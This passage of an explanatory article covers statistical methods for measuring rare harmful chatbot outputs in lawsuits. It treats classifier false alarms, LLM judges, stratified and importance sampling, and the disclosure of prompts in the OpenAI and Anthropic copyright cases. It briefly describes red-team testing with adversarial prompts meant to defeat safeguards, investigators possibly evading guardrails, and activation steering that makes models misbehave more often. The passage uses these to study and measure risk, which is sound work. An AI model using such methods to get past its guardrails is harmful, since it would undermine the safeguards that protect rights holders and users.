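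The news organisations have not yet offered their own rate for ChatGPT in their public summary judgment papers. PPC Land reports that they are pressing their claims about outputs only against Microsoft for now, because the sanctions motion against OpenAI is pending. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a broader theory, under which retrieving an article to base an answer on it is itself unlawful copying. If the court accepts this theory, a violation could occur even when the reply contains no copied words, and a count of matching replies would miss most violations. OpenAI responds that in more than 96% of the alleged cases, its browsing tool received only a search result with a short snippet.

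OpenAI has itself used a much looser measure. OpenAI (2025) says the plaintiffs conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations are unrelated to their claims about outputs. That leaves up to 2,000 that might be related, about 83 times the 24 verbatim cases. Both figures could be correct, since a conversation can concern a newspaper's content without copying any of it.

### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

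When the harm is something other than copied text, an expert can train software, called a classifier, to recognise it. A classifier can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs it does not flag.

Suppose a company holds 10 million conversations, and in 100 of them the chatbot encourages self-harm. The true rate is 0.001%. A classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would give roughly these results:

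| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that false alarms outnumber real cases by 111 to one. An expert who reported the share of conversations flagged as the rate of harmful ones would give 0.101%, which is about 100 times too high.

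If half a million of the conversations were harmful, the same classifier would flag 450,000 of them and only 9,500 harmless ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. Developers often test classifiers on collections in which harmful examples are common. A good result on such a collection can be accurate and still provide little evidence of how the classifier will perform on ordinary traffic. Overall accuracy is even less useful, because the classifier in the example is right 99.9% of the time, but software that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

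### Correcting the rate

In 1978 the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in disease screening. Let p be the true rate, q the share of conversations flagged, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged share combines real cases and false alarms:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

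In the example, q is 0.1009%. Subtracting the expected false alarms (0.1%) leaves 0.0009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.001%.

The correction is exact here because the example gives the true error rates. In a real case, an expert has to estimate them, and a small error in the estimated specificity is enough to make the corrected rate badly wrong.

| Specificity the expert assumes | Corrected rate | Harmful conversations implied |
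|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.0101% | −1,012 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 0.0010% | 100 |
| 99.91% | 0.0121% | 1,212 |

If the expert overestimates specificity by 0.01 percentage points, the estimated rate of harm will be about 12 times the true rate. Underestimating it by the same amount gives an impossible negative rate. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the expert assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 100 conversations to about 113.

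To measure a specificity of 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 384,000 randomly chosen harmless conversations. Reading the 10,090 conversations that the classifier flagged would be much easier, taking one person about four working weeks at a minute each. The reviewers would find the 90 real cases and exclude the false alarms from the rate. They would still have to estimate how many harmful conversations the classifier missed, which is difficult because only about one unflagged conversation in a million is harmful.

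### When people disagree

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and for many harms there is no better authority to check their judgments against. Reviewers need written criteria before they start. For self-harm, the criteria should state whether encouragement can be implicit, whether a scene in a story counts, and whether reviewers should judge a reply alone or with the conversation before it. A sympathetic reply such as "I understand why you feel that way" may be harmless early in a conversation and dangerous after the user has described a plan.

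In blind double labelling, two people judge each reply without seeing each other's labels. It also helps to hide which side is paying them and whether a classifier flagged the reply, since reviewers who know it was flagged may look harder for a problem. Mixing in replies whose correct label is already known shows whether reviewers follow the criteria and whether their standards drift as they tire.

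The percentage of replies on which two reviewers agree can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 replies and each labels 20 as harmful, but only ten replies get that label from both. They also agree that 970 are harmless, so their overall agreement is 98%. Yet they disagree about 20 of the 30 replies that at least one of them labeled harmful.

Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that adjusts for agreement by chance. If a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

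κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two reviewers who each labelled 2% of replies harmful at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so 98% agreement gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or only about 0.49.

OpenAI reported that clinicians who rated its models' replies agreed 71–77% of the time, which can be adjusted for chance agreement in the same way. If they judged about half the replies acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If they judged 80% acceptable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. A lawyer questioning an expert should therefore ask for the full table of labels rather than the percentage.

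How the expert treats disputed replies can also change the rate. In the example of 1,000 replies, the rate is 1% if both reviewers must agree that a reply is harmful, 2% if the expert uses either reviewer's labels alone, and 3% if one vote is enough. A third reviewer can settle disputes, but the result then depends heavily on that person. The expert should choose the rule before seeing the labels and report the undisputed and disputed counts separately. If the plaintiff would win on the ten undisputed replies alone, the court need not resolve the other 20.

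### Language models as judges

Experts increasingly use language models to label outputs against written criteria. A model can read millions of conversations and handles context and paraphrase better than a keyword search, but it can mislabel outputs, so someone has to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Studies have also found that models tend to favour their own writing, so a company that uses its chatbot to grade the chatbot's replies should expect questions about the grader's independence.

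Chungpa Lee and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from examples that people have labelled, then widen the confidence interval to reflect uncertainty in those estimates, since it would otherwise be too narrow.

Another approach, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample, and the expert uses the judge's average error on that sample to correct its labels on a much larger set. Suppose a judge reads 100,000 conversations in which users disclosed distress, and labels 4% of the replies harmful. It also reads a separate random sample of 2,000 such conversations, which people have labelled as well:

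| Labels on the 2,000 | Number |
|---|---|
| Judge and people both say harmful | 55 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 35 |
| Only people say harmful | 5 |
| Both say harmless | 1,905 |

The judge labelled 90 replies harmful, or 4.5%, and people labelled 60 harmful, or 3%. The judge's rate was therefore 1.5 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 4% gives a corrected rate of 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.9% to 3.1%. The human labels alone would have given 3%, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.7%. Adding the judge made the estimate about as precise as one based on 2,800 human labels alone.

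That improvement is useful but modest, consistent with recent research. In *AutoEval Done Right* (2025), Pierre Boyeau and colleagues found gains equivalent to having up to 50% more human labels. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Florian Dorner and colleagues proved that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it is assessing, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

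*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the Rogan–Gladen correction and derives conditions under which prediction-powered methods give more precise estimates. The two approaches also rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a random sample of the conversations at issue. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labelled examples from elsewhere, but only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on those examples as on the conversations at issue. That assumption is doubtful if the examples are difficult test cases, because a judge might wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies to tricky prompts about suicide but almost no harmless replies about cooking.

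Neither method removes the difficulty with very rare harms. If people labeled a random 10,000 of the 10 million conversations in the earlier example, where 100 are harmful, the sample would contain about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.1 harmful conversations. Prediction-powered inference would give a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points, roughly 60 times the true rate. People therefore need to spend most of their labeling effort on conversations that are more likely to be harmful.

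### What OpenAI's mental-health figures measure

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates are the best-known example of a company publishing rates for rare and sensitive conversations. They concern signs of distress or dependence in users:

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
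| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. An expert therefore can't divide one by the other to work out how many such messages each user sends. Adding the three rows together could count the same user more than once.

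OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the figures, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It did not publish the sensitivity or specificity behind these estimates. The specificity seems to need to be extremely high, because if a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, false alarms alone would account for the whole 0.01% of messages estimated to show possible psychosis or mania.

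False alarms also accumulate over a user's messages. At roughly 25 messages a week, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 0.25% of users if the errors fell at random, more than three times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania. Keeping wrongly flagged users below 0.07% would require a rate of no more than about one in 36,000 messages. OpenAI may have avoided this problem by requiring several signs before counting a user, or by having people check the flags. The errors may also cluster among certain users, such as novelists writing about mental illness, so that fewer users are affected. An expert relying on the figures in court would need to know which of these applied.

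These figures count distressed users rather than harmful replies, but they could serve as the denominator when calculating the rate of harmful replies to users at risk. Errors in the figures would then affect that rate. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations as suicidal, but only 500 are, and the chatbot gives a harmful reply in 20 of those 500. Dividing by all the flagged conversations gives a rate of 2%, but the rate in conversations with users who were actually suicidal is 4%. A loose definition of distress can therefore make a chatbot look dangerous to the public, because more users seem to be at risk, while making its replies to those users look safer than they are.

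## Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily

In the earlier example, a chatbot encourages self-harm in 100 of 10 million conversations. A classifier flags 10,090 conversations, including 90 of the harmful ones. If people labelled 20,090 conversations drawn at random from all 10 million, they would have less than a one-in-five chance of finding even one harmful conversation. If they instead labelled all 10,090 flagged conversations and a random 10,000 of the rest, they would find at least 90 harmful ones while labelling the same number of conversations.

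Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily is a form of stratified sampling, which divides records into groups and samples each group at its own rate. It is also two-phase sampling, because a cheap method such as a classifier or keyword search first screens every record, and people then label only some of them.

### Weighting each record

The 20,090 labelled conversations no longer resemble the population. At least 90 of them are harmful, or 0.45%, which is about 450 times the true rate. To correct for this, an expert weights each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general formula in 1952:

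estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if conversation i in the sample is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the chance that the expert's method selects that conversation. If people read one in five flagged conversations and find 18 harmful ones, each counts as five, so an estimated 90 flagged conversations are harmful. Adding the estimates for the two groups and dividing by 10 million gives the estimated rate.

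This method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true total over many repeated samples, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and 90 of them are flagged. If people read every flagged conversation and about one in 999 of the others, each harmful conversation they find counts once if it was flagged and 999 times if it wasn't. About 99% of such samples include none of the ten unflagged harmful conversations and give an estimate of 90. Nearly all the others include one of the ten and give an estimate of 1,089. No sample gives the true total of 100, although the estimates average to it.

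The variance, which measures how much the estimate changes from sample to sample, is roughly the sum of (1 − π)/π over all the harmful conversations in the population. A conversation that people are certain to read adds nothing to the variance, and each of the ten unflagged harmful conversations adds 998, so the standard deviation is about 100. It would be about 223 for a plain random sample of 20,090 conversations. Reading the flagged group therefore only roughly halves the standard deviation, although it increases the expected number of harmful conversations found from 0.2 to 90.

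In 1934, Jerzy Neyman showed how to divide a fixed number of labels among groups to minimize the variance. In this example, his rule would assign about 91% of the labels to the unflagged group. A flagged conversation would still be 94 times as likely as an unflagged one to be read, but the unflagged group is so large that it would get most of the labels. The standard deviation would fall to about 77. However, reviewers would find only about 16 harmful conversations, and a plaintiff who wants to show a jury examples may reasonably prefer the design that yields 90.

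### Why the unflagged group sets the upper limit

In a real case, the expert doesn't know that the classifier missed ten conversations. Suppose people label 10,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the rate in that group is probably below 3 in 10,000, so up to about 3,000 of the 9,989,910 conversations that the classifier passed could be harmful. The expert can report that there were at least 90 harmful conversations and probably no more than about 3,090.

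| Unflagged conversations labelled, none harmful | Harmful ones that may remain | Upper limit on the total | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,090 | 4 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 12 weeks |
| 100,000 | 300 | 390 | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 100 | 190 | 2.5 years |

The times are for one person working full time. Even after people label 300,000 conversations, the upper limit on the number of missed harmful conversations is 100, ten times the true number, and that is only if they find no harmful ones. With ten harmful conversations in the group, there is about a 26% chance that the 300,000 include at least one. If they include exactly one, the limit rises to about 158.

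A better classifier wouldn't solve this. Even if it flagged all 100 harmful conversations, people would still find no harmful ones among the 10,000 unflagged conversations they read, and the expert still couldn't rule out about 3,000 among all the unflagged conversations. An expert who uses the usual variance formula can miss this uncertainty, because the variance has to be estimated from the harmful conversations in the sample. If people read every flagged conversation and find no harmful ones in the unflagged sample, the estimated variance is zero.

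Whether a party has to pay for the extra labels depends on what it needs to prove. A plaintiff who has to show that a chatbot encouraged self-harm dozens of times can rely on the 90 confirmed cases and ignore the unflagged group. A defendant who wants to show that it happened fewer than 200 times has to account for the unflagged group too, which requires the extra labels.

An expert can get a tighter limit by assuming that the classifier catches the same share of all harmful conversations as of those users complain about. Suppose complaints identify 20 harmful conversations, and the classifier had flagged 18 of them. That suggests it catches 90%, so the 90 confirmed cases imply a total of about 100. But users probably complain most about blatant replies, which are also the easiest for a classifier to recognise. If so, it catches less than 90% of all harmful conversations, and the true total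 is higher.

### Elusion tests in document discovery

US courts have dealt with a similar problem in searches of company files. A party with millions of documents uses keywords or trained software to pick out the ones that may be relevant, and discards the rest. In an elusion test, people read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share is relevant.

Judges have encouraged such checks. In Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe (2008), the defendants used a keyword search to hold back confidential legal documents but handed over 165 of them by mistake. Judge Paul Grimm ruled that they had lost the right to keep those documents confidential, partly because they hadn't checked the search by sampling its results. In City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt (2018), Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston ordered a random sample of the documents that a keyword search would leave behind, with a margin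 of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. He considered this a reasonable and proportionate way to validate the search.

A sample of about 2,400 documents gives that precision, but it is far too small for a rare harm. In the example above, people could read 2,400 unflagged chatbot conversations, find no harmful ones, and still miss about 12,500.

A low elusion rate can also make a search look more thorough than it was. In the litigation over Biomet's hip implants, the company used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. It estimated from samples, at 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the discarded documents were relevant, or between 86,000 and 207,000 documents. It also estimated that between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection was relevant. The midpoints of these ranges imply that the keywords missed roughly two-fifths of the relevant documents.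 In 2013 Judge Robert Miller nevertheless declined to make Biomet start again, because he thought the cost would outweigh the likely benefit.

A 2018 order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation came closer to a proper stratified design. It required a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert had to label all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, finding 70% to 80% of the relevant documents was consistent with an adequate review.

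These rulings help an expert show that sampling the discards is an accepted method. They provide less support for any particular estimate, because parties in discovery only have to make a reasonable search. A search may be reasonable even if it misses a quarter of the relevant documents, but undercounting harmful outputs by a quarter could change the damages.

### Unequal periods in the Concord sample

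The 5 million records in Concord v. Anthropic also need weights, although nobody used a classifier to choose the records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Anthropic to draw 2.5 million at random from the 27 days from 22 September to 18 October 2023, and another 2.5 million from the 156 days from 19 October 2023 to 22 March 2024. If traffic had been constant, a record from the first period, before the lawsuit, would have been almost six times as likely to enter the sample as one from the second. Chen described Anthropic's user base as "rapidly evolving" in those months, and if it was growing, the difference was even larger.

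Suppose Anthropic held 500 million records, of which 50 million came from the first period, and that the sample contains 300 requests for lyrics:

| | Before the suit | After the suit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records held | 50 million | 450 million | 500 million |
| Records sampled | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 5 million |
| Weight of each record | 20 | 180 | |
| Lyric requests in the sample | 250 | 50 | 300 |
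| Estimated requests in all records | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 |

Dividing 300 by 5 million gives a rate of 0.006%. The weighted rate is 14,000 out of 500 million, or 0.0028%, less than half as high. If the two counts were swapped, with 50 requests before the suit and 250 after it, the weighted rate would be 0.0092%.

The publishers' own testing could produce a pattern like the one in the table. If all 4,659 pairs they had produced by May 2025 dated from the weeks before they sued, a one-in-20 sample of those weeks would include about 233 of them, while an even sample of the six months would include about 47. The publishers had originally planned to take all the records from a fixed set of days before and after the complaint was filed. Chen objected, warning of unusual activity around the filing, and proposed a simple random sample of the whole six months, which would have needed no weights.

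The equal split does give both sides a good estimate for each period, so they can compare Claude's behaviour before and after the lawsuit, but it makes the overall rate less precise. With the numbers in the table, and if lyric requests were equally common in both periods, the 5 million records would give about the same precision as 3 million drawn at the same rate from both periods. The margin of error would be about 14.5% instead of 11.3%.

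Van Keulen barred Anthropic from disputing that the sample represents the six months, but that shouldn't prevent Anthropic's expert from applying weights. A weighted estimate assumes that the sample is representative of each period, and only combines the two periods in the right proportions. The publishers might still object, so it would be sensible for the experts to agree on the weights before either side calculates a rate.

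### The 15,000 keyword records

Anthropic found the separate set of about 15,000 pairs by searching for song titles and lyrics. For 317 songs with distinctive titles, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told Anthropic to look for the word "lyrics" within 20 words of the title. Anthropic had wanted a limit of five words, and the publishers had wanted any record containing both the title and the word "lyrics".

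No weighting can turn these 15,000 pairs into a rate for Claude as a whole. Records that didn't match the search had zero chance of selection, so they can't be weighted by the inverse of that chance. If a user misspelled a title and Claude replied with slightly altered lyrics, both kinds of search could miss the pair, and the 15,000 pairs can't be used to estimate how often that happened. In the joint statement by Concord Music Group and Anthropic, the publishers said they would use the pairs to prove individual infringements by outside users, which doesn't require a rate.

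Van Keulen later ordered the publishers to count their own successful and failed prompts in this set too, but barred Anthropic from asking witnesses about the figures in depositions, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (2025) reports. With these counts, Anthropic can at least separate the investigators' success rate from everyone else's within the set.

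An expert could still use the keyword records in a population estimate by treating them as the flagged group in a stratified design. Suppose people find 6,000 replies with copied lyrics among the 15,000 pairs. Each counts once, because the search covered all the records. The expert then takes the random sample of 5 million, removes every pair that matches the keyword search, and looks for copied lyrics in the rest. If three turn up, all from after the lawsuit, each counts 180 times, which adds 540. The estimated total is 6,540, with a 95% interval of roughly 6,100 to 7,600. Pooling the 15,000 pairs with the 5 million would count some replies twice and give the rest the wrong weight.

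### Sampling harmful replies from the model itself

The same idea works when an expert generates new replies instead of sampling old ones. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt once in 10,000 tries. Asking it the same thing 500 times will usually produce no harmful answers. In importance sampling, the expert draws replies from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then uses weights to undo the alteration. For k replies, the estimated probability of harm is

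(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if reply xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the real model would give exactly that reply, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered model would. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a reply.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the altered versions by activation steering. They compared a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then added the average difference to its activity while it wrote. On 313 harmful requests and five openly available models, their estimates generally matched those from ordinary repeated sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

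The method requires the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so a plaintiff could not use it on a closed model without the company's cooperation or a court order. It also has a problem similar to that of the unflagged group. If the real model sometimes causes harm in a way that the altered one almost never does, most samples will miss that harm, and the occasional sample that includes it will give that reply an enormous weight in the estimate.

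*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't alter the model. A program starts many replies at once, pauses them at intervals and groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It then copies some replies in the groups that seem more likely to turn harmful and drops some from crowded groups. Each reply has a weight, which the program adjusts so that each group's total weight stays the same. This makes the final estimate unbiased even if the sorting is poor.

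Poor sorting can still make the estimate imprecise. In a test with a small model that writes children's stories, the best version needed a little under half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision, a gain of 2.16 times. Random sorting had a gain of 0.18, so it would have needed more than five times as many samples as ordinary sampling. The paper gives no such figure for the steering method of Angell and colleagues, but the same calculation from its reported results gives about 0.6, so steering did worse than ordinary sampling on this task. An expert therefore shouldn't assume that a gain of 10 to 20 times will carry over to another model or harm.

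Liu and colleagues also report that the steering method's average estimate was 35% off, compared with 1% to 4% for their better versions. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the reference rate is itself uncertain. The rate of 1.24 in 100,000 comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, well wide enough to include the steering estimate of 1.67. Single runs of even the best version varied by more than the rate itself, so an expert would have to average many runs.

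A judge may change the definition of harm after the sampling is finished. Liu and colleagues simulated this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, the steering method gave an estimate of 12.1, which was 58% too low, because they had set it up to find only the most toxic stories. The versions of their own method that sorted replies partly by the model's internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate.

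A weighted sample of logs can also be reused when the definition of harm changes, provided that every conversation had some chance of selection. If a judge ruled that implicit encouragement of self-harm also counts, people could relabel the 20,090 conversations and keep the same weights. The estimate would remain unbiased, but it could become much less precise. A classifier trained on explicit encouragement may not have flagged most of the conversations that now count as harmful, and each one found in the unflagged group counts as 999.

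## Measuring rates by testing the model

An expert can also send prompts to a model and count the harmful replies. This shows how often the model gives harmful replies to those prompts, but how often users received one also depends on what they asked. The test measures the users' rate only if the expert weights each kind of prompt by its share of real use.

Let w(x) be the share of real prompts that are of kind x, and r(x) the probability that the model answers such a prompt harmfully. The users' rate is

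Σ w(x) × r(x)

In a test, the expert's own mix of prompts takes the place of w(x). Suppose an expert tests whether a chatbot copies news articles:

| Kind of prompt | Share of real use | Share of the test | Replies that copy an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to any article | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about an article | 0.099% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Tries to force copying | 0.001% | 50% | 10% |

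The expert finds copying in about 5% of test replies, but users receive it in only about two replies per million. To estimate the users' rate, the expert replaces each row's share of the test prompts with its share of users' prompts. The users' shares have to come from logs, and the test prompts in each row must resemble what users write.

The expert also has to assume that unrelated prompts never lead to copying, and checking this takes a very large number of prompts. If 100,000 unrelated prompts produced no copying, the expert could conclude from the rule of three only that the rate for such prompts is probably below 30 per million. That limit is 15 times the users' total rate in the example.

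### The experts' prompting studies

Experts on both sides of the OpenAI litigation have tested the models, some using adversarial prompts, which are written to defeat a model's safeguards. The figures below come from OpenAI's briefs against the news organisations and the authors.

| Expert hired by | Size of the test | Works targeted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 68,000 outputs | 710 random articles | No regurgitation |
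| OpenAI | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts | 19 articles, one per outlet | On average, 2.3% of an article's content |
| The Times, Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts | Those plaintiffs' articles | Part of under 2.6% of the articles; on average, under 4.4% of each of those |
| Authors | Over 5.3 million prompts | The authors' books | Longest passage 1,899 words |

The earlier upper limit of one in 23,000 treated all 68,000 outputs as independent, but they may not be, because the test produced about 96 outputs for each of 710 articles. OpenAI says that a model is far more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, so some articles are much easier to reproduce than others. Applying the rule of three to the 710 articles instead gives an upper limit of 0.42% for the share of articles that could be reproduced with prompts of this kind. PPC Land's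 *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the news organisations have identified more than 10.8 million works, and 0.42% of those is about 46,000.

The plaintiffs' experts got text from a larger share of articles, and chance can't explain the difference. If the prompts in OpenAI's test could have extracted text from 2.6% of articles, its random sample of 710 articles would have included about 18 such articles. The probability of including none would be less than one in 100 million. The prompts, models and settings must account for most of the difference. OpenAI says the plaintiffs' experts used non-public models and settings available only through the developers' API. The experts' results are therefore good evidence of what the models retained from training but poor evidence of what ChatGPT gave its users. Developers' customers might have seen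 more copying, but the plaintiffs say OpenAI destroyed nearly all the API logs that could show it.

The 2.3% from the adversarial test is the average share of text recovered from 19 articles, not a success rate. The expert would get the same average by recovering 2.3% of every article, or by recovering 44% of one article and nothing from the others. The test also used one article per outlet, so the Times has the same weight as a small newspaper even though it has about 6 million of the 10.8 million works.

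OpenAI compares the plaintiffs' 4.4% with the 16% of a book that experts extracted in the Google Books case, where an appeals court found fair use. But 4.4% is an average over the articles that yielded some text, whereas the court described 16% as the most that searchers could obtain from a book. A fairer comparison would use the largest share recovered from any one article.

The 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones* are also a maximum. OpenAI points out that they make up only 0.62% of the book, and that the expert tested the models almost exclusively by giving them passages from the books to continue. The authors can answer that 1,899 words is several pages of the novel and about 16 times as long as the longest passage found in users' logs. Neither argument gives a rate, because the longest result tends to grow with the number of attempts.

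### When a party must disclose its failed prompts

Investigators' successes are hard to interpret without the number of attempts. By May 2025 the music publishers had given Anthropic 4,659 prompt-output pairs from their investigation of Claude. If all of them contained lyrics, the success rate would be 93% for 5,000 attempts but less than 1% for 500,000.

Anthropic asked for the remaining prompts, outputs and settings. Magistrate Judge van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in an order of 23 May. US law protects work product, material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, and gives the strongest protection to material that reveals the lawyers' thinking. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), another judge of the same court had held that lawyers' prompts reveal how the lawyers chose to question ChatGPT. Van Keulen agreed that failed prompts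 and their settings were work product.

A party can lose this protection by using part of the material as evidence, since presenting the helpful results and hiding the rest would be unfair. But it loses only as much protection as fairness requires. In May, van Keulen saw the publishers' pairs as examples of infringement, and it was still unclear how the publishers would prove that Claude gave out lyrics easily or on a massive scale. She left Anthropic free to ask again for more specific facts.

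By October it was clearer that the publishers intended to use their investigators' successes to show that Claude's guardrails, the safeguards meant to block lyrics, did not work. The joint statement by Concord Music Group and Anthropic quotes van Keulen's order of 12 October, which held that Anthropic must be able to present "the number of times its guardrails did not fail". She ordered the publishers to disclose totals but refused to make them reveal their investigators' usernames, because Anthropic could have used those to find the prompts.

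In her third order, on 18 December, van Keulen went further and told the publishers to hand over every prompt and output from the tests that investigators and client witnesses ran after the lawsuit began. The order, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025), covers prompts that lawyers drafted and then gave to investigators. The publishers planned to call witnesses to testify that they had obtained lyrics with prompts that "anyone could do". According to eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part*, van Keulen reasoned that Anthropic could not question these witnesses properly without comparing their successful and failed prompts, which might show, for instance, that they had deliberately evaded the safeguards.

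Van Keulen required only statistics for the tests run before the lawsuit. The publishers planned to use those tests mainly to show that lyrics were easy to get and that Anthropic infringed wilfully, so she thought the wording of failed prompts would add little. She also applied the fairness principle to the random sample of 5 million pairs, reasoning that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was "entitled to discover the ...". For all three sets, the publishers had to count clear successes, disputed results such as invented lyrics, guardrail refusals and other harmless replies.

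The parties can still argue about what counts as an attempt. Suppose investigators try 50 prompts for each of the 499 songs, and one prompt per song gets Claude to give out lyrics. Anthropic could say that 98% of attempts failed, and the publishers could say that Claude gave out lyrics from every song. Anthropic's figure measures how often the guardrails stop a single request, while the publishers' measures how many of the songs a persistent person can get lyrics from. Neither is the rate among ordinary users, who may make different requests and give up sooner.

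The Times faces a similar demand. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Magistrate Judge Wang for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, which the Times attached to its complaint to show ChatGPT copying its articles. It also wanted to question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The California orders don't bind Wang, but OpenAI's fairness argument is stronger if the Times uses the exhibit to suggest that copying is common, not just possible.

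The experts can also use the publishers' counts to remove the investigators' pairs from the random sample. Suppose the 5 million pairs contain 100 replies with lyrics, and 40 of those replies were to the investigators' prompts. Removing those 40 lowers the rate from 20 per million to 12. The investigators' pairs should also be subtracted from the 5 million, but subtracting a few hundred would make almost no difference.

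The experts can do this subtraction without knowing who wrote which prompt, but they need separate counts for the periods before and after the lawsuit. In the earlier example, each sampled record from before the suit stood for 20 records, and each one from after it stood for 180. Removing 40 replies would lower the estimated total by 800 if they all came from before the suit, and by 7,200 if they all came from after it.

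### Replaying real prompts

An expert can test the model on real prompts instead of invented ones by drawing a random sample from the logs, sending those prompts to the model again and labelling the new replies. The test then has the same mix of prompts as real use. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI researchers described a method of this kind for finding problems in new models before release.

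Replay is most useful for comparing two versions of a product. If OpenAI ran the same real prompts with and without its filter against copying, the difference would show the filter's effect. Comparing logs from before and after the filter is less reliable, because users may have changed what they asked.

Long conversations are harder to replay, since each message from the user responds to what the chatbot said. Suppose an old model encouraged a suicidal user for 20 messages. If an expert gives a new model the recorded conversation and asks only for the next reply, the test shows how the new model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, even though the new model might have kept it from going wrong. An expert could restart the conversation and have another model play the user, but would then have to show that the simulated user behaves like real users.

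Testers must also replay each prompt with everything that originally accompanied it, including the company's hidden instructions, any saved information about the user and any web pages the chatbot had retrieved. Redaction is a particular problem for the 20 million ChatGPT conversations. If it removed a newspaper's name or web address from a request, the model may not reproduce the article it gave the original user, which would make the measured rate too low.

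Replay doesn't make rare events any more common, so an expert should still sample suspicious conversations more heavily and weight the results.

### Which version, with which settings

OpenAI lists seven models at issue in the authors' case, including GPT-3.5 and the later GPT-4o. OpenAI says it kept improving its training against regurgitation throughout 2023 and 2024. A test of GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of what GPT-3.5 did in early 2023. The Concord sample has the same problem because Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 were released during the six months it covers.

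A pooled result can hide a model version that copies more often than the others. If OpenAI's expert divided the 68,000 outputs equally among seven models, each model produced about 9,700. Finding no copying in 9,700 outputs puts the upper limit on a model's copying rate at about one in 3,200, even if every output is independent.

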